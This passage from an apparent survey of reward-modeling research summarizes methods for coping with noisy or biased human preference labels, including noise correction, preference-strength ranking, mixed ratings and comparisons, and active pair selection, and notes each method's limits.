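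In real data, the chance that a preference label is flipped varies from pair to pair. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), estimated noise rates for public data sets range from slight to nearly 50%, and ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Some of that apparent noise probably reflects real differences in preference, which a correction would wrongly erase.

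When labeling errors tend to favor one kind of answer, correcting for noise can work worse than not correcting at all. *Learning Where It Matters* tested this by flipping labels so that shorter answers tended to win. When at least 20% of labels were flipped, Dr.DPO, which models noise explicitly, did worse than plain DPO. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to pairs with fragile score gaps, declined more gradually. The paper also reports that its method beat the alternatives under random flips, but that result needs independent confirmation.

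Nguyen and colleagues instead separate the win rates into a part that fits a single scale and a small set of corrupted pairs. Their method recovered the order of 15 answers to one prompt after they removed 10% of the pairs and corrupted another 10%. The method needs many votes on the same pairs, which training sets lack. It also can't detect a general preference for longer answers, because adding a length bonus to every answer's score leaves the data on a single scale.

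Using preference strength adds information to the comparisons rather than removing noise from them. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by how strong the preference seems. If four raters all chose A over B but split three to one for C over D, the reward model should learn a larger reward gap for the first pair. The method uses only the order of the gaps, not their exact size, and it can rank each rater's comparisons separately when some raters are slower or more emphatic than others.

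They tested three measures of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four votes per pair, using 30 seeds for each method. Agreement among the raters raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry, and matched the Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. The raters' own "slight" or "clear" labels added 0.6 points, which could be chance, and response times did not help. Even random strength rankings improved accuracy on MultiPref itself, so part of the gain there came from the form of the loss. Needing fewer pairs matters mainly to collectors who already pay for several votes per pair, and the method has not been tested in large-scale RLHF.

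Combining ratings with comparisons is promising but less developed. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score marks the line between good and bad. Ratings take little effort and sort the answers roughly, and comparisons then separate the best ones. In simulations with a fixed budget, the mixture beat either type alone when accuracy at the top of the ranking mattered most and the program chose which top items to compare. The method uses the same line between good and bad for all raters, so a harsh rater lowers the scores of whatever they rate.

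Choosing pairs well can also offset noise. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items and repeatedly paired those whose results were hardest to predict. Their method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairing did better only after more than 17,500. However, each item was compared up to 50 times, while an answer in a training set is usually compared once. The simulated raters also had no biases, such as favouring longer answers. Such biases would probably matter most on the close pairs this method selects.
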